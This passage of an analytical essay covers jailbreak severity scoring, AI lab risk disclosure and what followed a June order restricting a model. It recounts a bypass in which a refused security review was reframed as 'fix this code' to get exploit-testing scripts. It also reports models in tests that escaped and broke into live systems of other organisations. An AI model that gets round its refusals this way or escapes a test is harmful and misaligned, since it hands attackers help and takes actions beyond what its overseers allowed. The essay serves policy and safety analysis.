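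Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, gives an account that makes the bypass easier to assess. Mowshowitz quotes her at length in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. She says Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. The model refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and in several manual steps they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic describes one result as a demonstration of an exploit. Both may be describing the same thing, since a script that tests a repair generally has to trigger the flaw.

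The comparison case is a hypothetical block of text that makes Fable 5 carry out any hacking request it is added to.

| Criterion | Amazon's bypass | Hypothetical universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on the public evidence: weaker models reproduced the results | Highest: gives everyone the abilities Anthropic reserves for users of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Fairly low: several flaws, but one kind of task | Highest: works on every kind of attack |
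| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low: a simple request, then several manual steps | Highest: works on the first try |
| Discoverability | Disputable | Zero while a trusted tester keeps it secret; highest once somebody posts it |
| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-4 once public, and probably near the top before that |

The discoverability score for Amazon's bypass is disputable. The draft supports a zero because a trusted partner kept the technique confidential, but it also supports the maximum score because any programmer might find the technique by typing "fix this code".

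The disagreement doesn't change the result here because the zero for capability gain determines it. That zero depends on Anthropic's own tests of the flaws that Amazon happened to use. Mowshowitz proposes trying the bypass on real, unpatched code that only Mythos had managed to exploit, without telling the tester where the flaw is. If that worked, both the capability gain and the level would be high. The scale also has no level for "not yet known", which was the actual situation on the afternoon of 12 June.

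### A scale written by the companies it grades

Anthropic has an interest in how people grade jailbreaks of its models. Its main defence in June was that weaker models could do the same things, and under its scale that alone reduces a jailbreak to CJS-0. The criterion is still reasonable, because taking a model offline achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also banned itself from lowering scores, which it would not have done if it only wanted low ones.

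The larger problem is that labs currently grade reports themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but point out that labs often use unpublished rules and look bad if they admit to a serious jailbreak. They want an independent expert to hear appeals and, in the longer term, an outside clearinghouse like the one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores techniques from 0 to 10, with up to four points for the share of tested vendors and models that a technique affects. A technique that works on every company's models therefore scores higher. Anthropic's CJS measures whether the resulting help is available anyway, so a jailbreak can score zero if every company's models can do the task. The two scales are compatible because they measure different things, but a company could choose whichever score suited it. CNAS would also consider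 whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long task or only for a single question, which Anthropic's draft does not. This seems a useful addition because a real attack usually takes many steps.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber warns that Anthropic's CJS scale shares a weakness with CVSS, the standard score for software flaws on which it is modeled. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to patch, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The government has since replaced that approach. Similarly, CJS assigns the same level to a jailbreak whether it affects a customer-service chatbot or an agent that controls live systems, though the second case is much more dangerous. The newsletter's author would like an independent body such as OWASP, a security non-profit, to take over the work, but is also a founding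 member of OWASP's own AI scoring project.

So far the industry has done this work itself. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' own group, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Its criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan a new standards body, without government oversight, to open by early 2027. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, instead calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A rating that companies agree among themselves can help them set priorities, but it doesn't oblige any official to accept a CJS-0.

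### Saying that a danger is smaller than first stated

If Larkfield decides in September that Heron is less dangerous than it said in March, readers will suspect the company of minimising the danger, because it profits if they believe it. Larkfield may also be speaking just as it wants to launch a product or fight an order, and an evasive company would use the same phrases, such as "minor" and "others can do this too". To be believed, Larkfield has to show exactly what has changed.

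If a developer has retrained the model, it can repeat the March test with the same budget and publish both results. If the March figure was wrong, the developer should say so. Anthropic did something like this in May, when it published a check that confirmed far fewer of Mythos Preview's severity ratings than its April sample had.

If the safeguards have improved, the same outside testers should attack the old and new versions with equal effort. Larkfield should also say that Heron without safeguards is as dangerous as before. Otherwise, the next person to get past the safeguards will seem to have proved the company wrong.

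The argument is hardest to make once other developers' models can do what Heron does. Larkfield can repeat its tests on models that anyone can use, and may find that withholding Heron no longer protects many people. But the danger to the public has grown, because more attackers now have the ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls a related problem "risk creep". If each developer considers only the risk that its model adds to what is already available, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Measuring against a fixed baseline avoids this, but can penalise a careful developer when less careful ones go ahead. The forum left open which approach to use. Larkfield should therefore say that withholding Heron has become less useful, and in the same statement tell defenders to hurry.

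A company is also easier to believe when its risk estimates sometimes go up. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August, after its models' recent security incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low". The risk was of lesser harms, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic's report also described an unreleased successor to Mythos 5 as a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Each statement makes the other more credible, but METR's criticism of the report's figures for research speed showed that they don't make the whole report reliable.

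In June Anthropic did not publish its comparison with weaker models until 18 days after the order. If, before the launch, it had arranged for an outsider with less at stake to run such comparisons on any reported bypass, officials might have had the results within days.

### Saying less

A lab could decide that all this is too much trouble and say very little. Its opponents would have less to quote, and rivals and attackers would get fewer hints. Lawyers may prefer this too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who worry that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence.

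But silence leaves defenders unprepared, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that silence doesn't reliably protect sales. If Larkfield had said nothing in March and Heron Safe later failed, Larkfield would have no earlier statement to show that it expected small bypasses and had a plan for large ones.

A vague warning is often the worst choice. Officials can quote "too dangerous to release", but defenders can't learn from it what they need to fix. A lab that wants to say less would do better to cut the adjectives and keep the test results. It can withhold the details of an unpatched flaw and still name the model, describe the state of its safeguards and include the comparison.

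### Did the June order teach labs to keep quiet?

Officials used Anthropic's detailed warning to justify their order, so other labs could conclude that they should warn less, or keep their warnings too vague for anyone to use against them. The payoff example based on signalling theory leads to the same prediction when the risk of restriction is high.

If labs had learned this lesson, their warnings should have become rarer or vaguer from July onwards. These are some of the main things they published:

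| Date in 2026 | Publication | What it specified | Another reason to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI on models that escaped a test | They exploited an unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face could have told the public itself |
| 30 July | Anthropic on its own tests | Claude models had entered three organisations' systems | OpenAI had disclosed its incident nine days earlier |
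| August | Anthropic's risk report | 186 pages, covering unreleased models | Its own safety policy provides for such reports |
| September | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | A "Critical" rating for hacking | Its rules required extra safeguards at that level |
| October | Google on Gemini 4 Argon | Outside testing, monitoring and access rules | It was launching a flagship model |
| December | OpenAI and Anthropic on cryptography | No algorithms, methods or exact dates | The NSA had already urged faster upgrades |

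Labs clearly did not go silent, and the best evidence is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own past tests, which a lab that mainly feared punishment would have had good reason not to do. It found the three break-ins and urged other labs to do similar reviews.

The idea that warnings became vaguer has more support. OpenAI never defined the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet, and the December statement on cryptography was much less specific than Anthropic's July paper. But the December findings affected systems in use, so security concerns explain the difference in detail at least as well as fear of officials does. Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to officials for redacting METR's evidence.

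System cards and similar reports show no clear trend. The card for Mythos Preview was more than 240 pages long and the August report 186, but they are different kinds of document, and length is a poor measure of detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers awkward subjects, including the limits of the company's monitoring and changes to its redaction policy. The Future of Life Institute found in July that the leading labs' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. That finding could be a baseline for later comparisons, but it can't show a change by itself.

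All of this is weak evidence, covering about five months and three companies, two of which were preparing to sell shares. Over the same period, new legal duties in California and Europe were pushing labs to disclose more, and models became more capable, so labs had more to warn about. If the number of serious dangers doubled and the number of warnings stayed the same, labs would be warning about half as large a share of the dangers, and a list of publications wouldn't show it.

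Some of the silence also began before the order. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

A more visible change is that labs now make a point of involving the government before a launch. Google promised officials early access to Argon, and Anthropic expanded its early-testing arrangements as it got Fable 5 back. Labs may have learned from the order to clear their warnings with officials rather than keep quiet. But the president's executive order of 2 June was already encouraging early access, so this change too has more than one possible cause.

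Researchers could properly test the theory that fear of another order made labs vaguer by comparing the hacking and biology sections within the same system cards, using cards from before and after 12 June. They would check whether each section names the model version, the state of the safeguards, the comparison and the budget. Officials had punished a warning about hacking, not one about biology, so if the theory is right, the hacking sections should have lost more detail.
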